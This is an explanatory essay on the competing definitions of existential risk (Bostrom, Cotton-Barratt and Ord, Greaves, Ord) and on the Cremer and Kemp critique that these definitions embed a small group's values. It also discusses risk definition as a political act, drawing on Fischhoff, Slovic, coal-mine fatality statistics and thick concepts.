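# Does defining a risk to humanity require democratic authorization?

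## What does "existential risk" mean, and who settled its meaning?

Most researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, that is, the range or value of the futures still open to it. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. The term dates from the early 2000s. A small academic field, existential risk studies, is now named after it, and it appears in United Nations reports.

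The standard definitions of existential risk cover the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Extinction is a fairly plain idea, but defining humanity's potential requires some view of which futures would be worth having. Critics complain that a few researchers, most of them at a handful of elite universities, chose that view without asking anyone. Defenders reply that proposing a concept is not making policy and needs nobody's permission. The definitions agree on most cases but differ on a few important ones.

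### The competing definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (the number of people affected) and intensity (how badly each would fare). He called a risk "endurable" if people could recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill its victims or cripple them irreversibly. He classed existential risks as both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

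Bostrom gave four ways for this to happen. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, the technologically transformed successor he hoped for. In a "shriek", a posthuman world realizes only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable, for instance under a repressive world government. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value.

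The categories depend on a judgment of value, as Bostrom admitted. He wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In one case he considered, a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. A smooth transition eighty years from now would then itself be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would have died by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension. He left open the question of what counts as desirable.

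Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, moved the value judgment into the definition. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also redefined the four types of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a well-known critique of the field, summarize the new types: humanity dies out before reaching maturity; it never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses permanently or technology levels off ("plateauing"); it reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way; or it reaches maturity but falls into ruin before realizing its full potential.

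A world dictatorship with a slight chance of ending is hard to classify under this wording. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) pointed out that it seems wrong to deny that such a takeover is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because then the loss was not permanent. They instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever people care about and want in the world. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and the regime leaves a 1 percent chance of getting back to that future and otherwise nothing of value, expected value drops from 100 to 1. The takeover therefore counts as a catastrophe on the day it happens. A later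 escape counts as a separate event, an enormous gain, which they called a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

How large is a large fraction? The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, used extinction as the measuring rod. On one version of her test, an event qualifies if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where E is the expected value of the future and "extinction" stands for humanity's immediate but painless disappearance. In words, the event must destroy more than a fraction α of what sudden extinction would destroy. Greaves suggested 90 percent for α and thought 50 percent reasonable too, on the grounds that the concept is vague and the number should be equally so.

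Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book for general readers, returned to the idea of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He described it as getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia "with little or no value". Greaves regards this definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 wording. Ord dropped the mention of extinction as superfluous and used "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's clumsier phrase about intelligent life. His definition does not mention technological maturity.

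The narrowest definition leaves out potential and covers only extinction, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord phrased as "the end of existence of our descendants". They found it too narrow for some purposes. If a totalitarian regime rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone, then under this definition the catastrophe occurs at the eruption, although the regime had already done the worst of the damage. They still advised writers to say "extinction risk" wherever that term is sufficient, because everyone understands it.

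### Three outcomes, four verdicts

The definitions often agree. The table shows whether each of three outcomes would be an existential catastrophe under each definition.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out this century and leaves no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future looked good on balance | Yes |
| A war kills a tenth of humanity; full recovery follows | No | No | No, unless recovery was unlikely when the war struck | No |
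| A billion years of stable, fair life without major technological advance | No | Yes | Depends on what has value | Undecided until someone specifies "potential" |

Extinction is the easy case, but a definition in terms of expected value covers it only for people who think the future is worth having on balance. Greaves notes that some moral views give such priority to preventing suffering that early extinction might not be bad at all, and that it is unclear whether extinction would be bad on some "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

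The war would kill more than 800 million people, but no definition in the table unconditionally classes it as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom put even a conventional world war among the endurable risks, since humanity could eventually recover, though he added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. The field calls risks of this size global catastrophic risks. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, describes them as events from which society may recover but which may drastically alter its course or kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. Under the expected-value definition, the classification depends on humanity's prospects when the war strikes. If recovery was likely, little expected value is lost. If recovery was unlikely but happened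 anyway, the war was an existential catastrophe and the recovery a eucatastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp object that the standard definitions build in the values of a small group. They doubt that many people would class a fair, sustainable future lasting a billion years with nuclear annihilation. Bostrom's scheme counts both as existential catastrophes, though not necessarily equally bad ones, because a permanent plateau is a failure to reach technological maturity. His 2002 paper already lists "technological arrest" among the crunches. His one-sentence definition of 2013 refers only to "desirable future development", so a reader who thinks a fair, static world is desirable enough could accept the definition and still reject the verdict. The verdict follows from his typology, which treats technological maturity as the thing humanity must not miss.

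Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly wrote that Bostrom's definition compares what happens with the most optimistic future humanity could reach, so that failing to achieve something wonderful becomes a catastrophe in itself. They thought it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for events. Greaves gives the example of space settlement. Never settling another planet need not be a catastrophe, but an event that made settlement much less likely could be one. To judge the billion quiet years on the expected-value view, then, we need to know whether some event closed off a better future and how much better that future would have been.

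Ord's wording alone doesn't settle the question. The quiet world is neither extinct nor in ruins, and hardly a dystopia, yet it may have lost most of the futures once open to it. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book, Kritika Maheshwari takes Ord's "potential" to be the set of all futures that remain open. She observes that this set includes genocides and ages of mass suffering, and that one repair is to count only the good futures, however one understands "good". Ord deliberately postponed that choice. In a 2019 talk about the book, he proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low and stable level and only then hold a "long reflection" on which future would be best.

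Sundaram and Mani quote another definition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014. It covers the death of all humanity, or of so many people that the survivors could not rebuild society to current standards of living. Under this definition, a billion years at today's level would not be an existential catastrophe, because the comparison is with the present rather than the best attainable future.

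### Who wrote them, and how they became standard

In the twentieth century, Ord writes in *The precipice*, philosophers discussed the issues of existential risk under the heading of "nuclear ethics", and the conversation faded with the end of the Cold War. The term "existential risk" came later, from Bostrom. He presented an early version of his paper to an interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, and then circulated an expanded text. *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short notice from the Institute, includes his invitation for comments and suggestions. Bostrom published the finished paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal, in March 2002, while he was in Yale's philosophy department.

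Apart from the 2002 paper, every definition in the table comes from people then working at Oxford. Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened there in 2005 and has since closed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were also there when they wrote their 2015 report, and Cotton-Barratt had a second post at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Greaves wrote her survey at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The critics also worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

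Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, write that the field of existential risk began with a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. The group feared that uncontrolled artificial intelligence would destroy both that hope and humanity. Effective altruists then brought researchers and resources. People who joined later agreed that extreme global risk mattered, though not always for the founders' reasons.

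The early wording lasted mainly because people kept citing it. In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework. They call the comparison imperfect, and it is, since the older papers had years longer to collect citations and the count includes citations by critics. But later writing supports the same conclusion. Greaves thinks Bostrom's definition is probably the most cited, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, still reproduces his 2013 wording, though it treats extinction risk as a separate and narrower category.

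Most of the people doing the citing live in a few countries. When Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for English-language work on existential and global catastrophic risk up to 2024, authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 percent of the publications, compared with 3.4 percent for South America and 1.1 percent for Africa. The search misses much of the field's output, which circulates in online forums and informal documents, but including it seems unlikely to change the distribution much. The same review reports that no definition is settled or universally adopted. "Standard" here refers to uptake, the adoption of a proposed concept by other authors, and not to any vote or ruling.

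### Four things "authorization" could mean

Democratic authorization is approval by the people affected, or by their representatives, through a procedure that gives them an equal say. Bostrom's definition spread through a talk, a journal and many citations, none of which is such a procedure. But people who say that a definition needs authorization may want any of four arrangements, and a definition can satisfy one and fail the rest.

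*Prior consent* is the most demanding standard. The people affected would have to agree to a definition before anyone used it. For a risk to all humanity, that means about eight billion people, plus descendants who cannot answer. Consent also differs from wide appeal, because an author could make an idea compelling to everyone without asking for anyone's agreement. In his 2019 talk, Ord said he had looked for ways that people from many backgrounds and traditions could find his central idea compelling, and had kept to considerations he found compelling himself.

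*Consultation* requires only that whoever writes the definition invite and consider other people's views, while keeping the final say. Bostrom's request for comments was a consultation of sorts, with a self-selected audience. Even a far more inclusive consultation would produce advice rather than approval, so it could contribute to a democratic authorization but would not be one.

*Adoption by a representative body* means that a legislature or an assembly of states votes to accept a definition as official. The vote can come decades after a scholar coined the term, and it binds only those under the body's authority. In 2022, the US Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" for a statute, but that definition does not bind a philosopher in Oxford or anyone in Nigeria.

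Under a *standing power to contest and revise*, anyone may propose the definition, and it may go into use at once. There is no single moment of approval, but the people it affects can challenge it at any time, and somebody has a duty to respond and, if the challenge succeeds, to change it. Scholars have a loose version of this among themselves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord rewrote Bostrom's definition, and Greaves then tested and amended theirs. People outside the field can object too, but nobody has to answer them.

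## What do critics object to in how the term was defined?

The best-known objection came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp posted the 28th version of *Democratising Risk* online on 28 December 2021. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several grantmakers replied that they welcomed such criticism. The fear may have been groundless, but it suggests that scholars can find it risky to use even the loose power they have to contest each other's definitions.

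The paper criticizes what it calls the "techno-utopian approach", which it says underlies the standard definitions. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians hold that the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing, so adding happy people makes a world better. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to do the most good in the far future. To someone who accepts all three views, a technologically advanced future full of happy posthumans looks enormously valuable, and losing the chance of it looks like an existential catastrophe.

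Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified picture that individual authors match to varying degrees. Some of their reviewers denied that the approach exists or that it dominates the field. The argument about definitions doesn't depend on the label, because readers can check its premises against the definitions.

### The argument and its evidence

Cremer and Kemp do not number their premises, but their argument about definitions amounts to this:

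1. The standard definitions of existential risk contain contested values.
2. Few people hold those values.
3. Existential risk concerns everyone.
4. The scholars behind these definitions influence policy, and mean to.
5. Therefore these scholars should not decide alone what counts as an existential risk.

Bostrom's work includes contested values, such as technological maturity. He also wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. On that view, a world that freely chose to ban such enhancement forever might have caused its own catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord left "value" open, and Ord later did the same with "potential", so the claim that their definitions contain contested values needs a separate argument.

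The evidence does not fully support the claim that few people share these values. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Total utilitarianism is one variety of consequentialism, so its supporters must be fewer still. But philosophers are not a representative sample of humanity. They also do not agree on any moral theory, so a definition based on any other theory would face the same objection.

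For transhumanism, the evidence is a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 members who responded, 90 percent were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. The members were therefore a narrow group, but Cremer and Kemp admit that we don't know how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also cite two psychological studies of attitudes to future people and extinction. In one, support for adding future people varied with the context. In the other, how far lay people agreed with the field's experts depended heavily on how the questions were framed.

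None of this measures whether people would accept a definition of existential risk. Somebody could reject all three techno-utopian doctrines and still accept Ord's wording, perhaps out of a sense of duty to earlier and later generations. Greaves points to philosophers who argue that extinction might be enormously bad for reasons unconnected with total wellbeing. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support a concern about extinction but not strong longtermism. That is right, but the definitions don't include strong longtermism either. A definition tells us which events would be existential catastrophes, and we can accept it without agreeing on how much the living should sacrifice to prevent one. The claim that few people share the values is therefore plausible for the three doctrines taken together and for Bostrom's technological maturity, but nobody has shown that it holds for Ord's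 shorter definition.

Cremer and Kemp also grant that representativeness "says nothing about" whether the approach's philosophical pillars are right. Opposition to slavery, for example, was once a minority view. They object that relying on a single unusual outlook is dangerous when nobody knows which outlook is correct.

### Neutral wording and the Long Reflection

Leaving "value" and "potential" undefined lets readers supply their own values, but Cremer and Kemp think this is in one respect worse than Bostrom's approach. Bostrom stated his transhumanist commitments openly, so a reader who disagreed could allow for them. Researchers who use an abstract definition may fill it with their own values without noticing.

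Cremer and Kemp use *The Precipice* as their example. In it, Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, which they take to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe, and his last chapter dwells on expansion into space. They ask why a long future without industry should be abhorrent to people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. One reader of their forum post answered that infant and child mortality in such a world would be 48.6 percent, which people don't have to be transhumanists to find appalling. The collapse example shows that Ord relied on a value judgment, but not that the value was a fringe one. His enthusiasm for space is a better example, though a reader could ignore that chapter and still accept the definition.

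Ord would postpone such disagreements to his Long Reflection, after humanity has reached safety, or "existential security". Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because we cannot identify threats to our potential until we have some idea what that potential is, and we cannot tell that we have reached safety until we know which dangers count. We also cannot leave all the moral questions for later, because calling a future a dystopia is already a moral judgment.

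A defender of Ord can reply that we don't need a full account of the good to recognize some ways of losing it. A student who hasn't chosen a career can still see that leaving school at twelve would rule out most careers. Similarly, a large enough asteroid would remove almost every plausibly good future. Cremer and Kemp raise this reply and call it reasonable. They accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction, and that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, but they expect much more disagreement beyond that.

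Their concession protects much of the field's work, since research on asteroids or nuclear war can go ahead without a Long Reflection. It doesn't help when reducing one danger means giving up something other people value. Cremer and Kemp give the example of the pace of technology. A transhumanist sees slower progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while other people see faster progress as the threat, so either policy makes someone's idea of a good future less likely.

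Some of these disputes are partly about facts. Ord warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology has corrupted people's choices. One of his examples is a complete renunciation of technological progress, after which he argues that natural disasters would eventually destroy humanity. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that current technology and redirected resources couldn't protect us. They also see no reason why defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes should require every other dangerous invention.

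Cremer and Kemp cite Ord's best guess that natural extinction risk is at most about 0.05 percent per century. At that rate, humanity would survive for 200,000 years on average, which is about forty times the length of recorded history but a tiny part of the billion quiet years in their example. Scientists can study how well a static society could defend itself, but whether 200,000 good years would be enough is a question of value.

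Philosophers have a more formal way to act before they agree on values. They estimate how good or bad an outcome would be under each moral theory, multiply by their credence in the theory (how likely they think it is to be true), and add up the results. Cremer and Kemp doubt that moral theories share a common scale. They also warn that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the others once large future populations are counted. If someone gives total utilitarianism a credence of only 5 percent, but the loss of the far future is a trillion units of harm under that theory, the weighted loss is 50 billion. If a rival theory has the other 95 percent and puts the loss at a thousand units, its weighted loss is only 950. Total utilitarianism then determines the result, even though this person thinks it is almost certainly false. A method that seems to balance different outlooks can therefore restore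 the influence of the one the critics wanted to dilute.

The critics' last objection is that the abstract definitions are vague. They don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Two research teams could therefore draw up different lists of existential risks and have no shared test for choosing between them. Greaves later supplied one of the missing numbers with her extinction test. Researchers who apply it must still estimate the value of the future, and people with different values will enter different figures, but they will at least be able to see where they disagree.

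### Why shouldn't the scholars decide alone?

Nobody disputes that existential risk concerns everyone, but "everyone" can mean only people alive now or also include future generations. Cremer and Kemp compare the techno-utopian approach with what "most humans alive now believe". If a definition is about humanity's long-term future, most of the people it concerns may not exist yet. One early reply to the forum post complained that the paper never mentions the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. The complaint is fair, because even a perfect survey of present opinion would leave them out. But it lends little support to the scholars who wrote the definitions, since nobody appointed them to speak for future generations either.

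Cremer and Kemp argue that the charge of elitism applies to these scholars, even though they are not decision-makers, because their influence is growing rapidly and they are seeking it. The UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks in a 2021 report on the organization's future. Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was Britain's prime minister, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has passed the field's advice on to the British government. Bostrom published a paper in a policy journal on surviving dangerous inventions, with a box of policy implications, and promoted its argument in a TED talk viewed more than 2.5 million times.

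Those examples show that the scholars have access and ambition, but Cremer and Kemp's own test for an elite is harder to meet. They borrow it from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines an elite as a group that has decision-making powers and would be unlikely to result from a random selection of the population. A field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area certainly meets the second condition, but a mention in a prime minister's speech doesn't show that it meets the first. The examples also mostly concern the scholars' advice, and a minister could follow Ord's advice on pandemics without adopting, or even reading, his definition of existential catastrophe.

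Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a further principle to connect influence with a duty to share the choice. Cremer and Kemp appeal to two. One is prudence: since nobody knows which moral view is right, it is risky to let a tiny minority with one view have privileged influence over humanity's fate. A field could meet that concern by hiring people with different values, without involving the public at all. The other is fairness: people have a claim to a say in decisions about their own future. Fairness does support an equal say for everyone, but only over decisions, so the argument works for definitions only if writing one amounts to making a decision for other people. (They also argue that democracies judge better, which is a further reason to consult widely.)

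### What would they change?

Cremer and Kemp offer no rival definition of existential risk. They would divide the subject into four areas:

- Extinction ethics: how good or bad human extinction would be.
- Existential ethics: which forms of society are good or bad, in the present as well as the far future.
- Catastrophic risks: what contributes to global catastrophes, and how probable they are.
- Extinction risks: what contributes to human extinction, and how probable it is.

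Philosophers would lead in the two ethical areas, and scientists could study the risks without waiting for the philosophers to agree. Separate terms might also stop journalists from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six over the coming century, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

The separation is not complete, because even defining "extinction" requires deciding who must survive, which cannot be done by measurement. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the fate of *Homo sapiens*, whose living members they can observe and consult. Greaves thinks the loss of our species need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace it. If our descendants gradually evolved into another species, that would count as human extinction under a definition limited to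 *Homo sapiens*, but not under Greaves's.

Greaves also doubts that a purely descriptive definition would make disagreements about value easier to discuss. People with different values might either agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree on how bad they would be, or agree that all existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree on which events qualify. She finds neither clearly better. She prefers to keep the value judgment in the concept and let it prompt separate, less value-laden studies of the events that seem most likely to qualify.

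In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want. They too would let researchers study particular dangers without first settling what makes a future good, and they too accept that risk analysis will always involve some value judgments. They would leave the question of what counts as an existential risk to existential ethics. They suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject, because that should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

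The critics also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and the field to recruit people with a wider range of values, beliefs and backgrounds. They want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". For definitions, they ask for something closer to consultation and a real chance to contest the standard view, and they never propose a vote on the meaning of "existential risk". They want more surveys and public deliberation about the futures people hope for, and more competing frameworks among scholars.

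In places, however, Cremer and Kemp demand more than their proposal for assemblies would provide. They write that "which risks should be taken seriously" will have to be a matter of collective decision-making. A definition of existential risk largely determines which risks those are, since its purpose is to mark out the gravest dangers. If citizens vote only on policies, scholars will already have chosen the dangers those policies address. Cremer and Kemp don't explain how to reconcile this broader demand with their proposal. Anyone who thinks the choice of dangers matters as much as the policies will want the public involved earlier than the proposal requires.

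### How have researchers responded?

In May 2023, the two institutes where Cremer and Kemp had written their paper held a joint workshop on pluralism. Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023) then published a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, with eighteen signatories, including Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's own institute. The statement lists several definitions, including extinction and societal collapse, permanent loss of potential, and loss of expected value, and does not choose among them. Some signatories went further and saw existential risk as inseparable from threats to the existence of individuals, communities or specific "worlds". The signatories acknowledged that the field was not yet pluralistic, and wanted the power to support different approaches to be spread across the community instead of resting with a few funders. They wanted "genuine respect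 for and inclusion of" people outside the usual circle of experts, but did not ask for public approval of any definition.

On an effective altruism forum, readers of the statement asked where pluralism should stop. One pointed out that "differences are a strength", taken literally, would be a reason to recruit homophobes and supporters of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, whom the signatories presumably did not want. A defender of the statement agreed that the community would need boundaries and that negotiating them would be difficult. Cremer and Kemp's call for diversity has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which missing views the field should seek out, and that person will have some of the influence Cremer and Kemp want to take away from the present elite.

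Another response is to use the term more narrowly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical assessment of three common objections to worrying about AI, uses "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of human extinction. Cremer and Kemp expect the most agreement on that outcome. Under this narrower definition, permanent global tyranny would need another name.

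Critics and defenders partly agree on the public's role. In March 2024, CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, published a statement of principles that both he and Ord signed (CSER, 2024). It describes scientific methods and peer review as essential for identifying and measuring new threats, and adds that "everyone must have a say in how society responds". That gives the public a part in choosing the response, much as Cremer and Kemp's assemblies would. But researchers need some definition of an existential threat to identify one, and the signatories did not specify who should choose that definition.

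## In what sense is defining a risk a political act?

Risk analysts argued about who should choose a definition of risk long before anyone spoke of existential risk. In a 1984 paper in *Policy Sciences*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, writing with Watson and Hope, called creating a definition of risk "a political act". They meant that a definition expresses its makers' values, particularly their view of how much each possible harm matters to the decision at hand.

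The paper was about managing hazardous technologies. The three thought this could succeed only with an explicit and accepted definition of risk, but that the definition could properly change with the decision-maker, the technologies and the problem. Bostrom wrote his definition of existential risk for no particular decision, so their argument doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Turning harms into a number

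Fischhoff, Watson and Hope wanted to bring the value judgments into the open. Their method lists the harms a technology might do, gives each a weight, and combines them into an index. They applied it to six energy technologies and found that how risky each was relative to the others depended on how risk was defined.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two power sources produce the same amount of electricity. For each kind of harm, the worse source scores 100 and the other scores in proportion.

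| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 20 | 5 |
| Chronic illnesses per year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Score for deaths | 100 | 25 |
| Score for illnesses | 20 | 100 |
| Index if deaths get 70% of the weight | 76 | 47.5 |
| Index if deaths get 30% of the weight | 44 | 77.5 |

Source A is riskier if deaths get more than about 52 percent of the weight, and Source B is riskier below that. We couldn't learn which weight is right by studying the power sources further. An analyst who counts only deaths has in effect given illness a weight of zero, perhaps without noticing. Some rankings don't depend on the weights, though. If Source A caused 2,000 illnesses instead of 200, it would be riskier under any weighting, because it would be worse on both counts.

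Analysts make many choices before they reach the weights. As Fischhoff explained in *Risk*, a 1989 guide for the US National Research Council, they first have to decide how broadly to define the hazard. Lead solder in tuna cans may hardly seem worth worrying about, but lead in the environment as a whole does. Then they choose a unit. Counting lost years of life gives extra weight to the deaths of young people, whereas a plain death toll counts every death equally. In an annual average, a technology that kills ten people every year looks the same as one that kills a thousand once a century.

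Defining a risk also requires deciding what counts as part of the technology. Fischhoff wrote that much of the bitterness in disputes over energy risks concerned whether to include the risks of back-up power. Analysts must also decide whether public worry is itself a harm, and if so, whether to count the worry people feel or the worry they would feel if they knew the science. They often settle such questions by habit, following the custom of their discipline or the limits of an agency's jurisdiction, so a definition can express values that nobody consciously chose.

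The finished index may hide all this. MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, warned that combining factors by formula makes a measure "appear objective". In one common industrial method, engineers score a fault from one to ten for its severity, its frequency and the chance that nobody will detect it, then multiply the scores. If severity and frequency have equal scores, lowering either by one point reduces the product by the same amount, even if one change would save far more lives or money. MacKenzie's fullest description of a risk lists all the possible outcomes with their probabilities, and any single number discards part of that information. Since people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, MacKenzie suggested publishing several numbers, such as one each for cautious, neutral and risk-seeking readers. Readers would then not need to agree on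 one attitude to risk, but somebody would still have to choose which harms to include.

### Deaths per ton or deaths per miner?

The psychologist Paul Slovic illustrated the point with a case from a 1982 book by Crouch and Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee. The two measures moved in opposite directions because each miner was producing far more coal.

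Official figures support the claim for those years. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 deaths among 144,480 miners in 1970. Deaths fell by 60 percent, but the workforce shrank by 70 percent, so the death rate rose from 1.33 to 1.80 per thousand miners. Single-year rates fluctuate, however, and three-year averages around the same dates rise only from 1.43 to 1.53.

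The increase didn't last, and by 1972 the rate was down to 0.96 per thousand. Fischhoff's 1989 guide still described "today's coal mines" as marginally riskier per employee than those of thirty years before, but the rate had fallen from 1.44 in 1959 to 0.41 in 1989, so mining had become safer per employee as well. The agency has counted office workers since 1973, which lowers the 1989 figure a little but cannot explain so large a drop.

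A mine owner and a union could have disagreed about whether mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 while both citing correct statistics, one using deaths per ton of coal and the other deaths per thousand employees. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton more appropriate from a national point of view, because the country needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per thousand employees perhaps more relevant to a labour leader. In *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in a labour magazine, Silverman (1927) had already accused statisticians of using tonnage to cover up "the wholesale slaughter in American mines". Her figures, 2,500 deaths a year among about 850,000 workers, come to 2.9 per thousand.

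Slovic drew a stronger conclusion than Fischhoff, Watson and Hope. In 1999 he argued that whoever defines a risk also controls which solution looks rational, because a different definition is likely to rank a different option first. He called defining risk an exercise in power. He wanted the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them, partly to make the process more democratic and partly to improve the analysis.

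"Control" is too strong a word for the coal case. The statisticians who preferred to measure deaths per ton could not stop Silverman from dividing the deaths by the number of workers, since she had both figures. Defining a risk gives someone control over a decision only if the decision-makers rely on that definition and a different one would change the ranking. Slovic's claim is more convincing where a rival definition would need data that nobody has collected, because critics then cannot calculate the risk their own way.

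### Is "existential risk" a thick concept?

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Bad" is thin because calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what happened. "Selfish" is thick because a selfish act must also involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains.

In *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed three conditions for a thick concept. Empirical facts must guide how people apply it. Applying it must justify conclusions about what is good or what someone ought to do. Finally, interests and values must guide which things it covers, so that those things are united by their bearing on some common interest or value.

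"Existential risk" in its standard usage meets the condition about facts. Astronomers can find out whether a large asteroid is heading for Earth, and their findings affect whether it counts as an existential risk. Permanence is harder to establish, since nobody can observe that a dictatorship will last forever, but evidence is still relevant.

Calling something an existential risk also implies that there is reason to avoid it. The title of Bostrom's 2013 paper presents preventing existential risk as a global priority, and it would be odd to call a project an existential risk and add that this was no reason to avoid it. This would be less odd under the extinction-only definition, because someone who expects the future to consist mostly of suffering could agree that a comet threatens human extinction but deny that this is a reason to deflect it.

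What counts as an existential risk depends on values. An asteroid strike, a permanent world dictatorship and (for Bostrom) a technological plateau share no mechanism or death toll. They belong together only because each would supposedly deprive humanity of a future worth having. By contrast, biologists can tell whether a beetle has gone extinct without asking whether beetles matter. Values explain why people care about human extinction, but they affect what counts as extinction mainly in borderline cases, such as whether posthuman successors are survivors. "Existential risk" is therefore a thick concept in the standard usage, while "extinction risk" is at most a marginal case.

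Thick concepts don't necessarily make research biased. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) distinguishes defining a concept from finding out whether something falls under it. Its example is "hypersegregation", which the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton coined in the 1980s to describe the situation of Black residents in some American cities. Massey and Denton analysed twenty measures of residential segregation and found that the measures captured five patterns. They called a group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6 on four of the five. Values influenced their choices. For instance, they counted concentration in the city centre as a separate form of segregation, and pointed out that minorities there lived in the oldest and worst housing.

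Once they had fixed the definition, though, anyone could apply it. They measured one of the patterns, unevenness, with the formula

D = ½ × Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|,

where xᵢ/X is the share of a city's minority residents who live in neighbourhood i, and yᵢ/Y is the share of its white residents who live there. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, with 80 percent of the minority residents in one and 80 percent of the white residents in the other. The two differences are 0.6 each, so D is 0.6, just enough to count as high. A person who approved of segregation would get the same answer.

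The standard definitions of existential risk don't yet provide an impartial test. Cotton-Barratt and Ord left "value" for each user to fill in, whereas Massey and Denton put their values into numerical thresholds before applying the concept to any city. The Future of Life Institute's definition comes closer, because economists can measure whether survivors have regained today's living standards whatever they think of posthumanity. But fixing the values in advance makes the choice of who fixes them more important, so some philosophers want researchers to write such definitions jointly with those affected.

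### Four meanings of "political"

"Existential risk" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, so its definition expresses values. This is what Fischhoff, Watson and Hope meant by "political". Slovic meant that defining a risk is an exercise of power. People may also call a definition political because it shifts resources or carries public authority. These four senses give very different support to a demand for democratic authorization.

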